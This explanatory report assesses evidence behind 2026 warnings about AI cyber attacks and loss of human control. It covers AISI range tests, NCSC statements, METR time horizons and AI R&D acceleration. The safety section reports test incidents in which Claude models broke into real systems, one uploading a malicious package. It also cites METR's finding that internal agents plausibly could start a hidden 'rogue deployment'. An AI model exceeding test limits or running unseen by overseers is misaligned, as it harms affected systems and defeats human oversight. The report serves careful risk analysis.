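A perfect record in twelve runs does not mean that the model would succeed every time. Let *p* be the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy in a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹². The value of *p* that would make such a streak happen only 5% of the time comes from

*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

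If the true success rate were below about 78%, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty, so about 78% is the one-sided 95% lower bound. The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs, or about 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. All three bounds are high, so chance is a poor explanation of the result.

The bound applies only to Zero Energy under AISI's conditions. Another thousand successful runs on the same network would bring the bound close to 100% but wouldn't show how the model performs on any other network. Estimating its success rate on networks in general requires a sample of networks, and AISI tested only one. By the same formula, one success in one trial gives a lower bound of 5%, and even that assumes AISI picked the network at random from real ones, but AISI built it.

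The result also bears on OpenAI's rating of the two Astra models as "Critical" for cyber security, the top level of the company's risk framework. Under OpenAI's published definition, a model reaches that level if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, and they do support it on the second criterion, provided that a network without one of its standard protections still counts as hardened. They are not evidence that the models can defeat many critical systems, though a reader who sees the word "critical" in a warning could easily assume that they are.

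### From one network to British companies

The NCSC's post of 1 December responded to AISI's test result. The NCSC had to go beyond the test to be useful to British organisations, and the support for the post's claims varies considerably.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The most capable models found and carried out a complex attack path | AISI measured this on one network |
| The result is a significant step up in capability | Partly measured, since an older model failed the same test; AISI can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is than earlier ranges |
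| The newest models may be able to break into "a proportion" of British company networks, which the NCSC called "possible – perhaps likely" | Judgement |
| Defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks | Judgement, with some support from incidents |
| Open models will probably have comparable ability during 2027 | Forecast from a measured gap |

Board members will care most about the judgement on British networks. The NCSC applied it particularly to organisations that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security, or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard. It presumably reasoned that a model able to take over a carefully built network could also take over a carelessly built one. This is mostly sound. It would fail for a company with weak systems and an excellent team monitoring them, because AISI tested the models against strong systems that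 nobody was monitoring. But organisations that neglect basic security seldom have an excellent team, so the argument is strongest for the organisations the NCSC named.

The wording is vaguer than it needed to be. "A proportion" would be accurate whether the models could compromise 2% of networks or 60%. "Possible – perhaps likely" doesn't help much either, because only "likely" is on the official yardstick. Human attackers could already compromise a proportion of British networks, as ransomware attacks have shown. AI seems to have reduced the skill and money an attack requires. At the median cost in AISI's test, someone could make 100 attempts for under $17,000, although nobody knows how many would succeed against real companies.

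The NCSC itself stated the main limit, warning readers not to treat the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It also told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That advice needs much less evidence than the judgement about enterprise networks. An analysis written before any released model could complete The Last Ones would probably underrate AI even if Zero Energy had never existed.

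Other testers have also found a large, though less dramatic, improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". On a separate set of tasks that required a full attack from planning to completion, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

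Irregular's results make it unlikely that the improvement was a quirk of AISI's range. They also suggest that "every time" is specific to Zero Energy, since the same model failed most of Irregular's hard challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect what is hard for an AI model.

### The rise in observed attacks

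None of these tests shows what criminals are doing. The main British evidence on that is the NCSC's post of 24 November, whose authors included an incident handler and the agency's lead data scientist. Martin reports that they had seen a marked rise since September and traced the problem to software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security professionals had built such software for authorised testing, but attackers were combining it with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

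The agency did not publish a number, so "marked" could mean almost any increase that it noticed. It described the attacks more specifically, reporting that the AI agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run, but exploited familiar weaknesses. This agrees with the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks more than their aims.

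The post also reported, more reassuringly, that the agents made a lot of noise on a network and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. But an agency mostly sees the attacks that somebody detected, so its cases will include too many clumsy intruders and too few quiet ones. The post acknowledged part of this problem, warning that future attack software might put more effort into stealth.

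Burnham said on 30 November that more AI-assisted attacks had reached the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. This claim sounds more precise, but it gives no totals, so the numbers could be small. The NCSC supported victims in 337 cases in the year to August, or about 28 a month. If AI had played a part in one in twenty of those, there would have been about eight such cases in six months, and nine in November would have made the claim true. The NCSC receives more reports than it takes on as cases, so the real figures may be much larger.

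Burnham also did not say what counts as AI-assisted. The term could cover a fraudulent email polished with a chatbot, or an agent that carries out most of an attack alone. A victim can sometimes recognise an agent from its speed and exhaustive searching, but ordinary automated programs are fast too. A criminal who uses a chatbot at home to plan an attack leaves no sign of it on the victim's network. The count therefore probably leaves out much undetected AI use, and may include some attacks that did not involve AI.

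Victims may also have become better at spotting AI. The FBI had issued a notice in November about one of the attack programs, and the NCSC's post gave organisations a reason to look for it. The planned 24-hour reporting duty can't have contributed, because the government was still bringing in the bill.

A November count above the total for six months is more than six times the monthly average. If the true number of attacks had stayed the same, people must have become over six times as likely to recognise and report AI's part in them, which means they had been missing more than five in six before. That could have happened, particularly if few investigators had been looking, but some real increase in attacks is more likely than such a large change in habits.

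American agencies also reported attacks, without giving totals. CISA cited "numerous" incidents involving federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The FBI described campaigns since at least October in its 5 December notice, and others since at least August in its November notice. Skinner notes that the FBI did not identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible. These notices are good evidence that AI-enabled attacks are happening in the United States, but weaker evidence that they are increasing, because neither agency published a figure for an earlier period and October may only be when investigators first noticed the campaigns.

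Weeks of outages had also affected Microsoft and several US federal agencies. According to Skinner, officials attributed most of them to technical faults, although the Agriculture Department did report a cyber security incident. Most of the outages therefore don't support the FBI's warning, even though together they could look like a wave of attacks.

Japan has published the most useful numbers. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Japanese law has required companies to report such breaches since 2022, so a new legal duty is unlikely to explain the increase.

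However, the regulator counted break-ins of every kind, and people only suspect that AI was behind many of them. One intrusion at a firm that stores data for hundreds of clients could also produce hundreds of reports. The regulator could help a good deal by publishing the number of separate intrusions. Even so, the Japanese figures and the British statement come from different institutions with different counting rules, so a change in how one records incidents would not affect the other.

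The reports did not yet agree in September, when Martin found no rise in attacks to match the patching, so the incident data supported doubts about the warnings. By December, several sets of reports indicated that attacks had risen, and anyone who still doubts the rise has to explain why those reports are wrong.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Thursday 26 November the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, shut down its online services after an attack. They were still down five days later. On Monday 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had helped the attackers. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, was a little more careful in the Commons, saying, "We believe that this was a deliberate and malicious attack enabled by AI tools" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools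 enabled the DWP benefits hack*).

Burnham gave the speed and nature of the attack as grounds. Speed alone is weak evidence, because the NotPetya malware of 2017 spread through whole companies within minutes without any AI. The nature of the attack could be much stronger evidence, depending on what Burnham meant. He did not say whether investigators had found traces of a known attack program, or the pattern of rapid and exhaustive searching that the NCSC had described a week earlier. Either would have given them good reason to suspect an AI agent.

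Saying that AI "enabled" an attack is also a stronger claim than saying that the attackers "used" it. To establish it, investigators would need to know how the attackers got in and whether people with ordinary tools could have done the same. If they got in through an old, unpatched vulnerability, AI may have saved them a few days without determining whether they succeeded.

Ministers did not name an attacker, and McFadden said it would take time to identify who was responsible. Burnham said he had seen no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data, but the investigation was at an early stage and he did not say that no data had been taken. The government had ordered an urgent investigation and an expert-led review at the department, which should answer at least some of these questions. Logs from the department's systems could help investigators learn how the attackers worked. If the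 attackers used a commercial model, the company that runs it may have a record of their requests.

Ministers had a reason to mention AI, since an attack using a powerful new technology sounds more excusable than a failure to maintain old systems. The excuse is weak, though, because the NCSC believes ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the AI-enabled attacks it had seen. Ministers also had access to the investigators, and misleading the Commons can have serious consequences for a minister. On balance, AI probably played some part. A careful journalist would still keep the qualifier in McFadden's "we believe", and an analyst should not yet use the case as an example of what AI makes possible.

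### The sceptical case

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Sceptics had reason to doubt the warning, because the company also wanted people to admire the model. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

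The review supported the view that Mythos was ahead of a trend other models were already following, but not the view that Anthropic had invented the danger. Because Mythos was seven months ahead in April, the old trend would have reached the same level in November. A government that accepted Epoch AI's estimate therefore still had to prepare, but had a little more time.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the consulting firm had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between Mythos and its rivals. This supported the sceptics' argument that Mythos was less exceptional than the ranking had suggested. But it also weakened their case, because it meant that more models were dangerous and that withholding one of them would protect people less than Anthropic had hoped.

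By December, it was harder to doubt that the newest models could find flaws. The two Astra models found a route through Zero Energy that nobody had planted, and GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in real products during Irregular's test. These results concern later models, so they don't show that Epoch AI was wrong about Mythos in June, but they make it much less important to anyone deciding what to do now whether Mythos was overhyped. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts during 2026, so its staff had been underestimating the pace of progress.

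Much of the sceptical case still holds, though in a different form. The attacks that agencies describe still rely on forgotten passwords, exposed systems and missing updates. No public evidence shows criminals doing what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Sceptics who say that organisations mainly need to follow long-standing security advice largely agree with the NCSC. The disagreement is over how long organisations can take to do so, which depends heavily on when attackers get models as good as the ones AISI tested.

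### When attackers might have similar models

OpenAI runs GPT-6.2 Astra on computers it controls, so it can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Nobody can do either with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI tested without safeguards, which makes its result look artificial today, but that would be the normal condition for an open model of the same ability.

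According to KBY Technologies, AISI's work suggests that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. AISI's comparison of two recent open models gave a range of four to seven months, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the gap in cyber ability at the upper end of that range. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if a gap of four to seven months holds, open models would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC's own forecast, "during 2027", is looser and so more likely to be right, but an organisation that relied on it and planned to finish the work by Christmas 2027 could be six months late.

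The wait could be longer for several reasons. Developers of open models may match the leaders on ordinary test questions well before they match them on a long attack, where one mistake can end the attempt. They may also decide not to release a model that can carry out such an attack, or a government may stop them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run processed 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so an attacker with an open model would need to rent or own a fair amount of computing power.

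Other routes could be quicker. Attackers already buy illegal access to closed models, and the Booz Allen result suggests that cheap software can make up for a weaker model. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the same four to seven months would end between August and November, and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September. This is weak evidence of a link and may be a coincidence, since attackers hardly needed a model that good to find exposed passwords.

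Defenders can use the interval too. OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, so some will have months of practice with it before a comparable open model appears. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, still expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. AISI could reduce the uncertainty about dates by running each new open model on Zero Energy and publishing every result, including failures. The first success would give organisations a much firmer date than an estimate based on the average gap.

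## Checking warnings about losing human control of AI

AISI's directors told Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. No single test can settle that forecast, but readers can separately check the three narrower claims it rests on: that AI is taking over AI research, that current safety methods do not work reliably, and that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control is widening. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

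### What the companies report about AI research

Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Constantin notes that the directors cited the 26% figure in their letter. They were repeating Anthropic's own estimate, so the letter doesn't independently confirm it.

Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. If those models tend to give Claude too much credit, averaging thousands of ratings won't remove the error. Comparing the models' ratings with people's ratings of the same work might reveal it. The estimate also leaves out how much the work mattered. If Claude runs hundreds of small experiments that no researcher would have bothered with, its share of the work rises even though it hasn't replaced anyone. Still, if Anthropic rated both months the same way, such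 errors are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

Anthropic has also tried to measure Claude's research judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People presumably choose badly more often at difficult points, so Claude might compare less well on ordinary decisions.

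Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and had found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is also a self-report. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

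The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, which OpenAI's researchers choose. They probably learn which tasks suit the agents, which would raise the rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also hand over harder tasks as their confidence grows, which would lower it. The rate excludes the tasks researchers kept for themselves, presumably including many of those that are hardest to specify.

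OpenAI's use of its agents is some evidence that they are worth having. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these figures overstate what the use cost the company.

### METR's time horizons

METR tests public models itself, so its results depend less on what companies choose to disclose. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. METR measures the length by how long a human expert takes. In a simple version of the method, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* hours completes a task that takes a person *t* hours with probability

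1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about 6.2 more doublings, or about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

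In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks to examine how far to trust the trend. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models had passed that easier stretch by March 2025, so it can't explain their progress since then.

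*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

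The tasks the horizon leaves out matter more for the warning than these statistical doubts. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models to do better. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To remove people from AI research, a company would need models that can decide which experiments are worth running, and these results suggest that public models are still poor at that.

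The companies' own data also show shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on the company's work was probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

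These comparisons are rough, because the organisations count success differently and real tasks often come with unclear instructions. But unclear instructions are a normal part of research. OpenAI's lower figure is probably the better guide to how far AI has taken over research so far, and METR's trend is better evidence that this is increasing quickly.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure whether AI is speeding up AI development, which is closer to what the directors claimed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the review whose key evidence Anthropic redacted. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the review, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its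 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The main published evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

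Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain. Outsiders also can't reproduce the main result from released models. Even Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks the danger is urgent, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The acceleration becomes clear when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the argument, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

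Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company reported in August that AI had substantially sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators.

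The factor of two mattered because Anthropic uses it as an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That statement may appeal to investors, but it deserves more weight than one in a press release because a company can face legal penalties for misleading them.

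The directors had good reason to tell Burnham that there was "evidence" of faster development. That evidence is strongest for one company and for work with checkable answers. None of the measures shows AI doing research without people.

### The limits of safety methods

AISI holds that no known method ensures that a model acts as its developers intend. This is weak grounds for a warning, because no method ensures that pilots or surgeons act as intended either. It is more useful to know how often safety methods fail and how serious the failures are.

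The best-documented failures came from cyber security tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that the test environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

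The incidents are good evidence that training had not made the models reliably careful, but weak evidence that models have a goal of escaping human control. The models had orders to attack and a false description of where they were, so one could blame the people who set up the tests. But the models should have stopped when they saw signs that the description was false, and Anthropic found that they had given such signs too little weight.

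Anthropic investigated its own models, but its finding is more credible because it reflects badly on a product the company sells. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, so a fault peculiar to Claude is an unlikely explanation. The companies did not publish how many comparable tests they ran, and four incidents in a hundred runs would be far more worrying than four in a million.

For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing. This does not mean that METR found such a group, or that one could survive once people began looking for it.

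In December AISI also reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

These findings support the directors' statement that today's methods have "significant limitations". Their other statement, that no reliable evidence shows the methods will be good enough for much more capable systems, is harder to test because those systems don't exist yet. Developers could still produce some of the missing evidence by taking a safety method designed for one generation of models, applying it unchanged to the next two or three, and publishing how often it failed each time. If the failure rate stayed low, the directors' concern would look weaker, although a sudden failure in a later generation would still be possible.

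### Whether the gap is widening

To measure a gap, someone has to measure both sides of it. Suppose that the length of task AI can complete doubles every *c* months, and that the length of task on which people can reliably catch a model's misbehaviour doubles every *s* months. If *s* is larger than *c*, the ratio between them doubles every

1 / (1/*c* − 1/*s*) months

On METR's trend, AI capability doubles every 3.6 months. If oversight doubled every six months, the ratio of capability to oversight would double every nine months. If oversight doubled every three months, it would be catching up. The claim of a widening gap therefore depends on how fast oversight improves, and there is no accepted estimate of that.

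AI capabilities could also grow faster than oversight without people losing control, because oversight might still be good enough. A family's spending can similarly grow faster than its income for years before exceeding it. Forecasting a loss of control therefore also requires an estimate of how much of a lead people have now, which the public evidence doesn't provide.

The directors were extrapolating from rapid progress and known weaknesses. That is a reasonable basis for concern, and they were right to call themselves "highly uncertain". Several findings would strengthen or weaken the extrapolation.

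| Finding | Effect on the claim that the gap is widening |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators find a similar acceleration at other companies and can publish the evidence | Stronger |
| Models improve at tasks that need judgement as fast as at tasks with checkable answers | Stronger |
| Serious failures per thousand test runs rise from one generation of models to the next | Stronger |
| Safety methods developed on older models keep working on newer ones | Weaker |
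| Progress slows at a company whose computing power stops growing | Weaker |

Anthropic has described a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which rare cases of misalignment could compound as each generation of models builds the next, according to The Decoder. The company said that whether anyone could solve the alignment problem in that case is "something we are least certain about". Compounding is plausible because a model's flaws can pass into the models it builds. But models could also get better at finding such flaws, and no experiment has yet shown which effect would be stronger over many generations.

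### The dispute over recursive self-improvement

Metreweli called recursive self-improvement "imminent", and Burnham told MPs that it had come much closer. He also said that people at the leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript Byrne published. Some have said so publicly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules.

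Several independent researchers brought their forecasts forward in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In August, the one who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

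They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is consistent with attributing 80% of METR's twofold acceleration, measured in doublings, to AI, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give about 1.2 to 2.4.

Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The forecasts by Cotra, Mowshowitz, and Lifland and colleagues all appeared within six days of METR's report and relied heavily on it, so they are best read as several interpretations of one assessment of one company.

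Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes automating AI research from setting off an ever-faster explosion of progress. AI might soon do the first without the second. An explosion requires better models to supply more research labour, and that labour to produce enough extra research to improve the models by more than the original improvement. Suppose that a 10% better model supplies 20% more useful labour. If scarce computing power means that this labour adds only 8% to the research done, and the models then improve by 8%, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the loop fades. If both increases are 12% instead, each round is larger.

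Davidson took METR's results as strong evidence that full automation would come sooner, but only moderate evidence for an explosion. A twofold acceleration had already happened without being held back by computing power, which counts against the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. Shortages of computing power could still appear, and some improvements may work only in larger models, which need more of it to train.

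Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model, for example, still has to retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

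METR's results on judgement tasks support them on the last point, as does the difference between METR's long horizons and OpenAI's short ones. Their argument about organisations is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for the danger the directors described, because an AI company can adopt its own models within days without approval from another organisation, such as a hospital. If control failed inside one company, slow adoption elsewhere might limit the damage but would not have prevented the failure.

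The two sides could agree on all the measurements and still disagree about what AI will do once the easily checked work runs out. The public evidence makes full automation of AI research in 2027 or 2028 a serious possibility, but it does not support calling it imminent, mainly because models still do badly at choosing and designing research.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a scientific consensus document on the subject. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, which was published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes loss of control as a scenario where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The contributors concluded that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would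 make loss of control possible. They also reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

The report helps rebut claims that loss of control is either established science or fantasy. But its assessment of "current" systems is out of date, because it came out before Mythos Preview, the summer's test incidents and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its finding of wide disagreement has held up better, as the November forecasts showed.

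### Why the cyber warning is easier to check

Investigators can examine the logs of a hacked department, and agencies can compare this month's attacks with last month's. But no AI system has escaped human control in the sense that the International AI Safety Report describes, so nobody can calculate how often it happens or which precautions have prevented it. The absence of cases is only slightly reassuring, because until recently no system had the abilities it would need to escape control. Waiting for a first case could also be dangerous if people could not reverse it.

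Loose definitions make the problem worse. "Loss of control" could describe a test model that reaches the wrong network for an hour, or a permanent inability to shut AI down. Depending on which meaning they use, people could cite Anthropic's account of the same four incidents to say that loss of control has already happened several times or that it is still hypothetical. "Recursive self-improvement" has a similar range of meanings. Even with Anthropic's numerical threshold, there was disagreement. The company's public report put the acceleration below two, while METR thought the company might already have passed that level.

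Crashes are too rare to teach aviation regulators much, so they also collect reports of near misses. AI companies could similarly collect reports of tests in which a model exceeded its instructions or people noticed its behaviour late. If they used the same definition of an incident and published the number of test runs, readers could at least see whether such failures were becoming more common.

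## Combining warning and evidence to reach a decision

Checking a warning rarely settles whether the danger is real. A reader usually ends up with a rough probability and still has to decide whether to spend money, vote for a bill or do nothing. That decision depends on how much the warning should change the reader's estimate, and on how probable the danger must be before a particular measure is worth taking.

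### Updating on a warning

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a minister would give a certain warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3.

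The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A reader who gives the danger a 10% chance puts the odds at 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The minister's warning moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 3/12, or 25%. A second, independent warning of the same strength moves them to 9:9, or 50%. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the probability stays at 25%.

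These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often prime ministers warn of dangers that don't exist. Other numbers give quite different results:

| Starting belief | After a warning with ratio 1.5 | After a warning with ratio 3 | After two independent warnings with ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 56% | 79% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |

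Two people can hear the same warning, give it the same weight and still disagree, because they started with different estimates of the danger. A sceptic who starts at 1% can reasonably still think the danger unlikely after two good warnings.

The chance of hearing the warning if there were no danger is the easiest part of the ratio to forget. If an agency would warn 90% of the time when a danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is only 1.125, and a warning raises a 10% belief in the danger to about 11%. An agency that wants a bigger budget or fears blame is more likely to warn when there is no danger. Silence is also evidence. The minister in the example stays quiet 40% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, so silence halves the odds and lowers a 10% belief to about 5%.

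The starting belief has to come from somewhere other than the warning. A company can begin with the share of similar companies that suffered a serious attack last year, but nobody has a comparable figure for losing control of AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of such risks is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. That is a good reason to distrust any single number. But a legislator still has to vote, and can try several starting beliefs to see whether the decision changes. If the decision is the same at 1% and at 30%, the missing data matter much less.

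### Warnings that repeat one another

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used likelihood ratios to work out when a second opinion should count. Let *H* be the claim that the danger is real, and let *X* and *Y* be two officials who warn of it. The combined ratio is

[P(*X* warns | *H*) / P(*X* warns | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* warns | *X* warns, *H*) / P(*Y* warns | *X* warns, not *H*)]

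The first bracket is 3 in the example above. If *Y* repeats everything *X* says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so *Y* adds no evidence. Goldman compares this to a guru with slavish followers, whose number is no reason to believe the guru.

An official *Y* who passes on 40% of *X*'s true warnings and 40% of the false ones also contributes nothing, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is 1. *Y* adds evidence only if *Y* is more likely to repeat a true warning than a false one. If *Y* does some checking and passes on 80% of the true warnings but only 50% of the false ones, the second bracket is 1.6, and the reader's belief rises from 25% to about 35%.

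Goldman describes two ways to earn that extra weight. *Y* might reach the conclusion independently, as a second eyewitness or a second experimenter would. Or *Y* might hear *X*'s reasons, look for flaws that *X* had not considered, and agree only after ruling them out. GCHQ's mathematicians would have done the second if they checked the discovery behind the American encryption warning.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that both are valuable for the same reason. Two professional testers of AI models may each decide for themselves and still share a blind spot, such as assuming that a model that succeeds in the laboratory is dangerous in the real world. An investigator who has spent the autumn working on hacks at companies is less likely to share it.

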